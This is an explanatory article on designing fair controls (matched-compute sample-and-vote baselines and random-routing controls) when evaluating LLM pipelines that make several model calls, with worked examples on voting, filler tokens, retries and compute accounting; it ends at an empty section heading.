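# Matched-compute and random-routing controls for pipelines that make several model calls

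## What is compared, and what do the two controls do?

Matched-compute controls and random-routing controls are two ways of testing software that calls a language model several times to produce one result. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes in text and returns text. One request and its output make up a *model call*. A *single-pass baseline* answers, judges or filters each item with one model call. A *multi-call pipeline* uses two or more calls on at least some items. Developers usually build such a pipeline around an idea, such as having several copies of a model debate a question, giving each kind of question its own specialist instructions, or putting suspicious requests through a second safety check. If the pipeline then scores higher than a single call, people tend to credit the idea.

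The pipeline also uses more computation than a single call. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that leading models scored higher on seven difficult benchmarks when given more computation at answering time, though the gains varied widely. A higher score therefore has at least two possible causes, and we cannot distinguish them by comparing the pipeline with a single call.

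### A judge that makes three calls

An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores outputs or chooses between them. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a survey of such judges, distinguishes pointwise judging, where the model scores one output at a time, from pairwise judging, where it picks the better of two. This section's example is an invented pairwise judge that receives a question and two answers, A and B. Its developers have written four rubrics, or lists of what a good answer should contain, one each for factual accuracy, reasoning, following instructions and style.

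The first call reads the question and both answers, then chooses a rubric. The second judges the answers with that rubric. The third reviews the verdict and confirms or reverses it. On comparisons that people have already decided, this pipeline matches their verdicts more often than a judge that makes one call with a short, general instruction.

Real judges can be more elaborate than this. In CourtEval, one of the systems in Yu's survey, a grader scores a text, a critic challenges the score, a defender argues for the text, and the grader then revises the score. It is reasonable to credit the rubric, since *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that without one, scores inflated and different judges' scores diverged. But the rubric is only one of the differences between the three-call judge and the one-call judge.

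The most obvious other difference is the number of calls, three against one. The gap is usually wider in a debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) points out in *PACE*, a framework for comparing such systems fairly, that K agents talking for T rounds make roughly K × T calls, so five agents talking for three rounds make about fifteen calls where a single agent makes one.

The pipeline also processes more text, which is measured in *tokens* (words or fragments of words). Call two's input includes the question and both answers again, plus the rubric, and call three's input repeats most of that and adds the verdict. Instructions alone can make up a large part of the input. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) added about a page of written guidance before data-science tasks, and the average input grew from 287 tokens to 1,293.

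The review also gives the pipeline a chance to correct a slip. If the reasoning in the second call leads to A but the answer it gives is B, the third call may well catch the error, and it could do so with any rubric or none.

The amount of instruction also differs, which is easy to overlook. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a task in which a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. In the original set-up, the feedback step clearly asked for all of the concepts, but the first prompt did not. With GPT-3.5, seven calls with self-correction raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the researchers put the missing requirement into the first prompt, one call covered 81.8%, and adding self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the flaw was in the comparison,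 so a newer model would not have fixed it.

Live tests can also combine the effects of several changes. *CascadeRec* (2026) describes a recommendation system that sends only some requests to an expensive model. In a production test lasting more than a month, the system cut inference cost by about 10% compared with the older one. *CascadeRec* notes that this figure covers everything that shipped with the new system, so it does not measure the saving from routing alone. The rubric judge's advantage over one call likewise combines several effects.

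### Matched compute: keep the budget, remove the idea

A *matched-compute control* is a simpler system with the same inference budget as the pipeline but without the idea under test. For the rubric judge, the easiest one to build runs the plain one-call judge three times on the same question and takes the majority verdict. This is called *sample-and-vote*, or self-consistency. It works because a model's output is usually partly random, so three runs of the same prompt can give different verdicts. With two answers to choose between and no ties allowed, three verdicts always produce a majority.

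Both systems now make three calls, but the control has no rubric, no choice of rubric and no review. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a stricter definition that is well suited to testing communication between calls. Under this definition, the comparison system may run several separate lines of work, but no call may read another line's output, and a fixed rule such as counting votes must combine the results. If another model call read the three verdicts and chose among them, it would reintroduce some communication.

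The pipeline's total gain then splits into two parts:

pipeline − one call = (pipeline − matched control) + (matched control − one call)

The last bracket is the gain from the extra budget without the idea. The bracket before it is the remaining difference, which the idea may explain and which can be negative. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's version, the middle term is the *best* score that any system without communication could reach on that budget, which nobody can observe directly. If a vote over three plain verdicts uses no more than the pipeline's budget, its score is a lower limit on that best score, so the remaining difference is an upper limit on what the idea adds beyond it. He also warns that the equation only divides up the difference in scores and does not identify causes.

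Huang and colleagues already asked for baselines with comparable inference compute in 2023. Agreeing on how to measure that compute has proved harder. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) holds the total number of model calls fixed, whereas *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) fixes the number of reasoning tokens. The two rules can require different baselines for the rubric judge. Three plain verdicts match it in calls, but they probably use fewer tokens, because their prompts contain no rubrics and no earlier verdict.

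The matched-compute control removes the rubric, the choice of rubric and the review all at once. If the pipeline still wins, any of these could be the reason, however closely the budgets match. A developer who wants to know whether *choosing* the rubric was worth a model call needs a different experiment.

### Random routing: keep the pipeline, remove the match

A *route* is the path an item takes, which can be a number of calls, a particular model, or a set of instructions such as a rubric. The *router* is the component that picks the route. In the rubric judge, call one is the router. Many routers exist mainly to save money. *RouteAudit* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that run a cheap check first and escalate to stronger judges only when needed.

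A router can look sensible and still contribute little. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 21 datasets and 33 models, found that several recent routing methods, including widely used commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. A *random-routing control* tests the router's contribution. It runs the same pipeline with the same routes in the same proportions but assigns them to items at random, so the only difference is that routes are no longer matched to items.

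"Random routing" can mean two rather different things, depending on what the router decides.

With *random content*, each item receives a rubric, specialist or context at random. Suppose the rubric judge's router picks the accuracy rubric for 40% of comparisons, reasoning for 30%, instructions for 20% and style for 10%. In the control, call one still runs, but the experimenters ignore its choice and draw a rubric at random in the same proportions. Two answers about the melting point of tin may therefore get the style rubric. Calls two and three run as before. Without call one, the control would use less compute than the pipeline. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) likewise includes any model call needed to find the route in the compute used for routing.

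With those proportions, a random draw will still agree with the router on 30% of comparisons (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) reports similar leftover matches in an experiment where agents kept records of which peers were worth consulting. Its control shuffled the records among the peers, but 47 of the 144 records learned about agents holding the evidence were still assigned to such agents afterwards. Half of these were agents' records about themselves, which the shuffle left in place by design.

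*Random allocation* means choosing at random which items receive extra calls. Consider a *safety filter*, a model or pipeline that decides whether a request or response may go through. In this example, a cheap model reads every request and passes the 10% with the highest uncertainty to a stronger model for two more calls. The share passed on is the *escalation rate*. The control also sends 10% of requests to the stronger model, but selects them at random. It makes the same number of extra calls to the same model with the same instructions. If the original filter does better, the cheap model's uncertainty helped identify requests that benefited from a second look.

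The rubric judge makes all three calls for every comparison, so it has no allocation to randomize, and random content is the control that fits it. A pipeline that chose a rubric and also decided which verdicts to review would need both random content and random allocation, in separate runs, because randomizing both decisions in one run could not show which of them had been useful.

### How far the placebo comparison goes

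Drug trials face a similar problem, because patients who take a new pill get both the drug and the experience of being treated. In a placebo-controlled trial, the comparison group receives a treatment that looks identical but lacks the test drug, according to CACRS's *Controls of Clinical Trials* (2023), a set of slides on trial design. Guidance on control groups from the FDA, the US drug regulator, lists this design separately from one in which the comparison group gets no treatment. The one-call judge resembles the untreated group. It lacks the rubric, the extra calls and the review, so a difference in scores could come from any of them. Like a placebo, both controls restore some of what accompanies the treatment being tested.

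*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) uses a placebo to study small models that retry a programming task after their code has failed a test. One group of retries received information learned from the errors. A placebo group received a prompt of the same form with the useful content removed, and every group had four attempts per task. İşcan requires the real information to beat first a baseline without any intervention and then the placebo. In 40 hard cases, retries with the real information produced at least one program that passed the public tests in 10 cases, and retries with the placebo did so in 12. The sample is small and the models are very small, and İşcan does not claim that the real information and the placebo are equivalent.

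In such designs, the real content sometimes does better than the sham. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a structured reasoning template with three sham templates of similar structure. The real template scored higher than all three on a measure of consistency, although its lead over one of them was not statistically significant.

Unlike a placebo, the random-content control is not inert. It uses the real rubrics but gives many of them to the wrong items, which could make the judge less accurate on those items. So if the rubric judge beats this control, the right rubrics may have helped or the wrong ones may have done damage, and we can't tell from the gap alone how much each contributed.

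A misplaced rubric could plausibly make results worse. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) had a language model predict the results of clinical trials. Its predictions were worse when the prompt named an unrelated drug, such as the allergy medicine loratadine in trials of heart and metabolic treatments, than when it named no drug at all. Rubrics may also influence verdicts on their own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a rubric's text predicted a judge's verdicts better than chance, even without the answer being judged. The paper reports this as an association and does not claim a causal effect, but the result makes it hard to assume that a misplaced rubric has no effect.

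Mismatched content can also raise a score. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a debate in which each of five agents saw only part of the evidence, and a second version in which messages from unrelated items replaced the other agents' messages. The real debate was right on 18.2% of items and the mismatched one on 24.8%, which is about what guessing among four options would give. The real debate probably did worse partly because its messages kept agents stuck on the same wrong answer. An agent whose four peers all named that answer abandoned it about 4% of the time in the real debate, and 63% of the time when it read irrelevant messages. The mismatched version also used 48% more tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of message content.

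A similar argument arose in medicine over REDUCE-IT, a trial of an omega-3 drug that used mineral oil as the placebo. The trial reported 25% fewer major cardiovascular events in the treated group. *Unraveling the discrepancies between REDUCE-IT and STRENGTH trials with omega-3 fatty acids* notes that a marker of inflammation rose by a third in the mineral-oil group, so harm from the oil might explain part of the apparent benefit. The FDA thought the oil was unlikely to explain all of the benefit, and *Do patients benefit from omega-3 fatty acids?* stresses that the changes were very small in absolute terms.

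A further comparison group helps show whether the treatment improves results or the control worsens them. In the data-science experiment, Huang compared the written guidance with equally long guidance about setting up office supplies, which he describes as a control and "not a harmless placebo", and with the bare task. Models passed 67.5% of tasks with the relevant guidance, 66.9% with the office-supply text and 68.3% with nothing added. None of these differences was statistically significant, but without the bare-task score, which was the highest, a reader might have credited the guidance with a slight benefit. For the rubric judge, the nearest equivalent is a run that keeps all three calls and gives every comparison the same general rubric.

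## Why can extra model calls raise a score without adding useful content?

The rubric judge could beat the single-pass baseline even if its rubrics contributed nothing. Extra calls let a system average out random mistakes, choose from more candidates, compute for longer and repair broken outputs. They also give developers more places to use a better model or prompt. A pipeline may benefit from several of these at once.

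### Voting removes noise

Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of being right on every comparison, and its mistakes are independent, meaning that one error doesn't make another more likely. We ask it three times and take the majority verdict. All three verdicts are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five verdicts, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Any pipeline that ends in a vote, as many debates do, can become more accurate in this way without a better judge.

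Voting can also lower accuracy. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. With two possible answers, voting helps only if the judge is right more than half the time. With more options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered.

The gain from extra votes can be much smaller on a real test than the textbook figure, which applies only when every comparison is equally hard. Say the judge is right 95% of the time on half the comparisons and 45% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 70%, but three votes raise that only to 70.9%, and nine votes lower it to 68.9%, because the extra votes make the judge wrong more often on the hard half.

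Using different models doesn't necessarily solve this, because they often fail on the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

A standard formula from survey statistics describes how much such overlap costs. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of two voters, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of the average vote, meaning how much that average would fluctuate. If each vote is right with probability p, the average of K independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/K. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (K − 1)r. The K votes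 are then as steady as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

Nine votes with a correlation of r = 0.44 give 9 / 4.52, or about two effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a number close to this, measured on a real panel of judges. Adding voters soon stops helping much because the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters give only about ten effective votes (*Odds Law*, 2026).

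"Two effective votes" describes only how steady the average is, not how accurate the panel is. Two independent votes at 70%, with ties settled by a coin toss, are right exactly 70% of the time, so treating a nine-member panel as two voters would imply that it gains nothing. The actual gain depends on how the voters overlap. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers voters who, with some probability, all copy one common vote and otherwise vote independently. With nine voters at 70% who copy 44% of the time, the majority is right 81.3% of the time. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) instead uses the effective votes in a bell-curve approximation, which gives about 73% for the same accuracy and correlation. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula also assumes the voters' errors vary by similar amounts. The effective vote count is useful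 as a warning about redundancy but predicts scores poorly.

Shared errors can also limit a panel's accuracy, however many votes are added. In *Odds Law*'s analysis, as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the probability that a shared cause pushes its members' accuracy below 50%. In the example with easy and hard comparisons, this happens on half the comparisons, so adding votes would move accuracy toward 50%. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, examined 174,384 votes by 28 models on four yes-or-no screening tests. Their predictions matched the results better when they allowed for shared errors (R² of 0.967) than when they assumed independence (R² of 0.840).

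The control is sample-and-vote, which runs the pipeline's own model several times and takes a vote on the answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) applies it to Self-Refine, a method in which a model answers, criticizes its answer and rewrites it. Three rounds take seven calls, so the fair comparison is with seven separate attempts and a vote. Running sample-and-vote with different numbers of attempts gives a curve of accuracy against compute, and a method's extra calls are worthwhile only if its accuracy is above that curve. In models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, Self-Refine and a related method, Reflexion, scored lower than repeated sampling that used the same number of tokens.

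### More candidates give selection more chances

In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. The vote could not find those answers, but a reliable checker could. Where one exists, as it does for many puzzles and for code that comes with tests, every extra attempt is another chance to succeed. A model that solves 16% of problems in one attempt would solve 93% in fifteen if each attempt were an independent draw with the same chance. (A safety filter that blocks whenever any of several checks objects also gets more chances, both to catch a harmful request and to stop a harmless one.)

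When a pipeline combines repeated attempts with criticism, a higher score may come from the attempts alone. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested whether the content of the criticism mattered, using 100 puzzles that required coloring a set of points so that no two connected points shared a color. GPT-4 solved 16 puzzles with a single answer, but only one when it criticized its own answers for up to 15 rounds. It had produced a correct coloring at some point in 40 of the puzzles, but as critic it never recognized one, and it usually objected to connections that did not exist.

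The researchers then replaced the critic with a program that checked colorings correctly. The score rose to nearly 40%, and it made no significant difference whether the program reported only that the answer was wrong, named one error or listed them all. Finally, they dropped the feedback and had GPT-4 answer the original prompt 15 separate times. The program picked out any correct answer, and the score was again 40%. That is well short of 93% because GPT-4 would usually fail again on a puzzle it had failed once.

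GPT-4 changed 94% of the connections that the program named as errors. It changed the same share when the program deliberately named correct connections as errors, so it was following the feedback without checking it.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), a follow-up, repeated the test on more tasks. Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, Blocksworld asks for a plan to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with its terms disguised. In the four middle columns, a correct checker decides when to stop.

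| Task (100 puzzles each) | One answer | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | 15 separate attempts | 25 separate attempts | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% | 6% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% | 4% |

On three of the tasks, naming the error changed the score by two points at most, which is well within the noise for 100 puzzles. On Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, and even 25 separate attempts did not come close to that score. The last column shows how much the checker mattered, since taking the most common of 15 answers barely improved on one answer.

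Later results are mixed. *iFlip* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly edits a text to change its label. Random feedback did better than no feedback on three of four tasks, with the largest rise from 0.508 to 0.672, so some of the benefit did not require feedback about the actual text. By contrast, *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) compared revision guided by a trained critic with plain regeneration on the same output budget. The critic brought substantially larger gains in a simulated web shop and a simulated science environment at every stage of training tested.

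*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that adding a self-critic raised small models' scores in most settings, for instance from 55.6% to 58.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. It concludes that the critique does more than increase the token budget. But comparing results with and without a critic is weak evidence for this, because removing a critic normally removes its tokens too.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses a better design. The same model revises the same first drafts under four conditions: with no critique, with one generic critique for every draft, with a shuffled critique written for another draft, and with the draft's own critique. The first two conditions show the effects of a second pass and of a general request to improve. The shuffled condition is a random-content control, and only a gain over it indicates that the critique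 has to fit the draft. If a checker exists, the experiment also needs a condition in which the checker picks from the same number of separate attempts.

### More tokens give more computation

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it reads or writes. A longer prompt or output therefore allows more computation before the answer, even if the extra text is meaningless.

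Early tests suggested that models could not use the extra computation that added tokens provide. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced a model's written reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning the model had produced for the question. The dots brought no gain on eight multiple-choice tests, although real reasoning had raised accuracy on algebra problems from 28% to 43%.

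Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a model can learn to benefit from dots placed before its answer. They trained a very small model to decide whether any three items in a list summed to zero. It reached 100% accuracy with the dots and failed without them, even with five times as many training steps. The model learned to use the dots only when its training also included worked solutions whose steps could run in parallel. They thought the large models of the time were unlikely to benefit from the dots.

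Some newer models do benefit from filler without any special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and the point where the model had to answer. On questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, its score rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Qwen 3 improved only slightly on a letter puzzle and not at all on addition. Filler placed before the question did not help on these tasks, presumably because the model could not work on a question it had not read.

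Brauer and colleagues also copied a model's internal state at the filler positions from one question to another. The second answer shifted toward the first question's answer, so the model was using those positions to compute. They also cite earlier tests of commercial models by Greenblatt, in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts.

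Repeating text can also help because most language models read from left to right, so they process the start of a prompt without access to the end. If the prompt appears twice, the model processes the second copy with the whole prompt already available. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven models with doubled prompts on seven benchmarks, in several configurations. Repetition was significantly better in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The threshold for significance was lenient, but chance alone would produce only about seven such results. The earlier *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question and found no effect, so the benefit may depend on repeating the answer options or surrounding text too.

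Pipelines often repeat prompts without anyone intending it as a technique. For example, if a reviewing call receives the conversation so far and then the question again, its input contains the question twice.

Leviathan and colleagues also padded prompts with full stops to the length of the repeated version, and the padding did not help. Both they and Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3, but on different tasks, and Brauer and colleagues gave the model five worked examples that contained filler. These differences may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict. The benefit of filler evidently depends on the task and the set-up, so developers need to test for it in their own pipelines.

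In nearly all the tests where filler or repetition helped, the models had to answer without reasoning in writing first. When Leviathan and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, repetition won 5 comparisons, lost 1 and tied 22. An LLM judge that outputs only "A" or "B" is therefore more likely to benefit from filler or repetition than one that writes out its reasoning before deciding. Two more baselines, each using one call per item, would show whether this is happening. One would pad the prompt to the length of the pipeline's final prompt, and the other would repeat the prompt.

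### Retries repair unreadable outputs

The scoring program sometimes can't extract a verdict from a judge's output. The model may omit the verdict, write "both are good" or reach its output limit. Suppose this happens to 4% of single-pass verdicts, the program counts them as errors, and the judge is right on 75% of the rest. Its score is 0.96 × 75% = 72.0%. A pipeline that retries once after an unreadable output, with the same 4% failure rate, leaves only 0.16% of items without a verdict. It scores 74.9%, almost three points higher, even though the judge is still right on 75% of the readable verdicts.

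The size of this gain depends on how often retries fail and how the experimenters score unreadable outputs. If half the retries fail because some items reliably confuse the model, the pipeline reaches only 73.5%. If the experimenters assign a random verdict to each unreadable output, the baseline scores 74.0%, and a retry that usually works adds about one point. Kohli used random assignment in the nine-judge panel. Fewer than 0.1% of verdicts there were unreadable, too few to matter, but 21 of the 28 failures came from one model, Llama 4 Maverick, so retries can help a single model more than the overall rate suggests.

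A pipeline can repair outputs even without an explicit retry rule. The rubric judge's third call may receive a garbled verdict and write a clean one, and a vote over three verdicts can still produce a result if one is unreadable. To remove this advantage, experimenters should give the single-pass baseline the same output format, extraction program and permission to retry, and count its retries in its budget. They should also report how many outputs were unreadable before and after the retries, so that readers can recalculate the effect of the retries.

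### A stronger model or more tuning can look like a better design

Suppose one model drafts an answer and a second model reviews it. On their own, the first is right 70% of the time and the second 85%. If the reviewer always replaces the draft with its own answer, the pipeline scores 85%. Review then appears to add 15 points if the baseline is the first model, but the pipeline does no better than the second model alone.

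The difference between the models can be less obvious than size. In an experiment from *ToolRM* (2025), a model that answers directly revised its work using comments from a critic of the same size that reasons at length first. With a specially trained critic, accuracy was 11.4 points higher than with no critic, but only 2.0 points higher than with the untrained version of that critic. So 9.4 points came with adding the untrained reasoning model, and some of those might be available by having that model answer alone. (The special training did have another benefit, since it cut the critic's average output from 3,211 tokens to 1,111.)

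*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) guards against this by keeping the critic at 0.6 billion parameters, the smallest size in its family, while varying the sizes of the drafting and revising models one at a time. It then removes the critic and lets the reviser work directly from the draft. Any gain from the critic in that comparison cannot come from using a larger model as the critic. For most pipelines, running the strongest model from any stage as a single-pass baseline is a simpler check that catches much of this problem.

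Extra calls can also appear to help when developers tune a pipeline's prompts for much longer than the baseline's. Some of the resulting gain is real but comes from better prompts rather than more calls, as in Huang and colleagues' concept-writing task, where the first prompt omitted a requirement.

The rest of the increase can be luck. On a test of 200 items, the score of a system with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If developers test ten equally good versions of the pipeline and report the best score, that score will be about five points too high on average, assuming the versions' scores vary independently. Scores on the same items tend to be correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces the excess to about 3.5 points. The score of a baseline that the developers ran only once does not have this upward bias.

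The remedy is to tune both systems equally. Developers try the same number of prompt versions for each, choose between versions on the same development items, and run each final system once on test items that nobody has used for tuning. If the pipeline has four prompts and the baseline has one, they can instead match the total number of trials, so that the baseline's single prompt gets as many attempts as the pipeline's four prompts combined.

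## What has to be equal for compute to count as matched?

Developers who tune both systems equally must still decide how much computation each may use. They can measure it in model calls, generated tokens, all tokens read and generated, arithmetic operations, money or elapsed time. These measures often give different results, so a control that matches the pipeline on one can fall far short on another.

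### A ledger for one debate

Suppose three copies of a model, usually called agents, debate a question over three rounds. The question and instructions take 200 tokens, and each answer takes 300. In round one, each agent reads only the question. In round two, it also reads the three answers from round one, and in round three, it reads all six earlier answers. The control is sample-and-vote with nine samples.

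Both systems make nine calls and generate 9 × 300 = 2,700 tokens. The control reads 9 × 200 = 1,800 tokens, but the debate reads far more because the agents keep rereading one another:

3 × 200 + 3 × 1,100 + 3 × 2,000 = 9,900 tokens

The table is based on invented figures: a model with 8 billion parameters, prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million generated, and a speed of 100 generated tokens per second.

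| Unit | Debate | Nine samples | Samples that fit the debate's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Generated tokens | 2,700 | 2,700 | 9 |
| Tokens read and generated | 12,600 | 4,500 | 25 |
| Arithmetic operations | 202 trillion | 72 trillion | 25 |
| Money | 2.34 cents | 1.53 cents | 13 |
| Elapsed time | 9 seconds | 3 seconds | depends on the hardware |

The choice of unit can decide the result. Matching on one unit might give the control a vote of nine samples, while matching on another might give it 25. If each sample were right 70% of the time and errors were independent, the vote of nine would score 90% and the vote of 25 would score 98%. A debate that scored 95% would beat the vote of nine and lose to the vote of 25. In practice, errors overlap, so the gap between the two votes would be smaller.

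Real debates show the same imbalance between reading and writing. In a debate measured in *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), a small model generated about 4% more tokens than it did without any exchange, but read about five times as many.

The arithmetic row counts two operations per parameter for every token read or generated, a rule of thumb from *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026). The rule omits most of the computation in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) counts m(m + 1)/2 pairs of tokens for a prompt of m tokens, so a 2,000-token prompt has about 100 times as many pairs as a 200-token prompt. The omitted computation adds little to the total at these lengths, but it matters for debates with very long transcripts.

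Software can also save its work on a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same text. If all three agents received identical prompts that only grew at the end, the debate would process only 2,000 of its 9,900 input tokens from scratch, and the nine samples only 200 of their 1,800. The debate's budget would then allow 15 samples. *Rerank Before You Reason* (2026), which compares search agents, therefore lists reused input separately. It also estimates operations per token, because a token takes more operations to process in a larger model.

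A pipeline that uses fewer tokens can take longer to run. The nine samples can run at the same time, but round two of the debate can't start until round one has finished. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), runs with several agents used about 63,000 tokens on average and runs with one agent about 121,000, yet the runs with several agents took the longest. The two groups worked on different tasks, so this doesn't show which design is more efficient.

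The best unit depends on the question. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers who want to know why accuracy rose can reasonably control for compute, but buyers need the cost in dollars. Technical measures can mislead buyers. In June 2024, one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although both used a similar number of parameters per token. Because prices change, Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing input and output token counts alongside the cost, so that anyone can recalculate it.

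Experimenters can also run the control at both ends of the range, with nine votes and with 25. If extra votes don't lower accuracy on this test, a debate that beats the vote of 25 wins under every count of tokens, money or calls in the table, and a debate that loses to the vote of nine loses under all of them. If the debate beats the vote of nine but loses to the vote of 25, the result depends on the unit, and the experimenters should say so.

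### Budgets allowed, budgets used and averages

An agent can use far fewer tokens than its limit allows. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) allowed a single agent up to 8,192 reasoning tokens, but it stopped after about 275 on school mathematics problems and about 535 on a harder set of multiple-choice questions. Treating the limit as the agent's actual compute would overstate it by a factor of at least 15.

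Asking for a certain output length in the prompt is even less reliable. In an example from *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024), a model asked to use 50 tokens used 86, and a request the researchers considered unreasonable produced 157. Newer models may follow such requests better, but confirming this requires counting the output tokens.

As *What Does a Token Cost?* points out, experimenters who set aside enough compute for the longest output the limit permits know that no call can exceed it. But equal limits can still be unfair if one system needs longer outputs. Bertalanič and Fortuna began with a limit of 350 tokens per turn and found in pilot runs that it badly disrupted the required answer format on one of their two tests, especially for one model, so they raised it to 1,024 tokens for that test. The safest procedure is to run the pipeline on development items, record what it uses,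 and choose the number of control samples from that record.

Compute can be matched on average or on every item. Suppose a pipeline makes one call on each of 900 items and eleven on each of the 100 it rates hardest, for a total of 2,000 calls, or an average of two per item. A control that distributes 2,000 calls without regard to difficulty matches that average but makes far fewer calls on the hard items. If the pipeline does better, the reason could be what its extra calls do or which items get them.

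Matching every item removes the second explanation. The control takes one sample on each of the same 900 items and a vote of eleven on each of the other 100. However, it now benefits from the pipeline's judgment about which items are hard. This is the right control for testing the content of the extra calls, but it would hide the benefit of a pipeline whose main idea is to spend compute selectively. (Random allocation, with routes in equal proportions, tests that idea more directly.)

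### Which baseline gets the budget?

*Sample-and-vote* is the usual choice for testing whether communication adds anything beyond repeated attempts. It needs answers a program can count, so it suits verdicts and multiple-choice questions better than essays.

*One longer reasoning pass* tests whether dividing the work helps at all. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* gives a theoretical reason to expect that it often doesn't. The argument rests on the data processing inequality from information theory, which states that processing a message cannot add information about its source. An agent that reads another agent's summary therefore can't learn more about the evidence than the evidence contains. One agent with all the evidence should do at least as well on the same number of reasoning tokens, if it uses everything in its prompt perfectly. Real models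 don't, and the paper predicts that several agents become competitive when a single agent uses a long prompt poorly, or when the group uses more compute.

In *a generic second look*, the model sees its answer again with a plain request to check it. This shows whether a reviewer's special instructions matter. For the rubric judge, this control would keep the review call but leave out the rubric.

*Self-correction without exchange* is a closer match for debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna had ten agents answer in three rounds and then vote. In the control, each agent received the same revision instructions and its own previous answer, but nothing from the others. This separates the effect of exchanging answers from the effect of revising, although the debating agents still read much more text. Another control gave agents reasoning about unrelated problems. With one of the models on a mathematics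 test, this raised the input from about 3,100 to 11,100 tokens per problem, still short of the 15,800 in the debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge that the unrelated reasoning may also have contained useful arithmetic.

*A larger model at the same price* is a useful comparison for deciding what to buy. One sample in the ledger costs 0.17 cents and the debate costs 2.34 cents, so the same money would buy one call to a model with token prices nearly 14 times as high. If that model scores better, the debate is a poor purchase. The comparison reveals little about why the debate works, because the two models differ in too many other ways.

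A badly chosen control is too easy to beat. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, debate scored higher than the single agent with the 8,192-token limit in all four comparisons. But sample-and-vote had the same advantage over that agent without any messages, so the agent was a weak baseline, because it made one short attempt. Experimenters should try several of these baselines on development items and compare the pipeline with the strongest one that fits the budget.

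Equal compute also means little if other conditions differ. Both systems need the same model version, sampling settings and scoring rules, as well as equal tuning and the same method of extracting answers. Providers can update a model without changing its name, so it's best to run both systems in the same period. Kapoor and colleagues found that developers of coding agents had used different versions of one benchmark. Two groups dropped the problems that came without example tests, while a third wrote tests for them. Many reported agent scores were higher than in all five reruns and some reported baseline scores were lower than in all five, and either error makes a new design look better than it is.

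### The 2024 proposals and what followed

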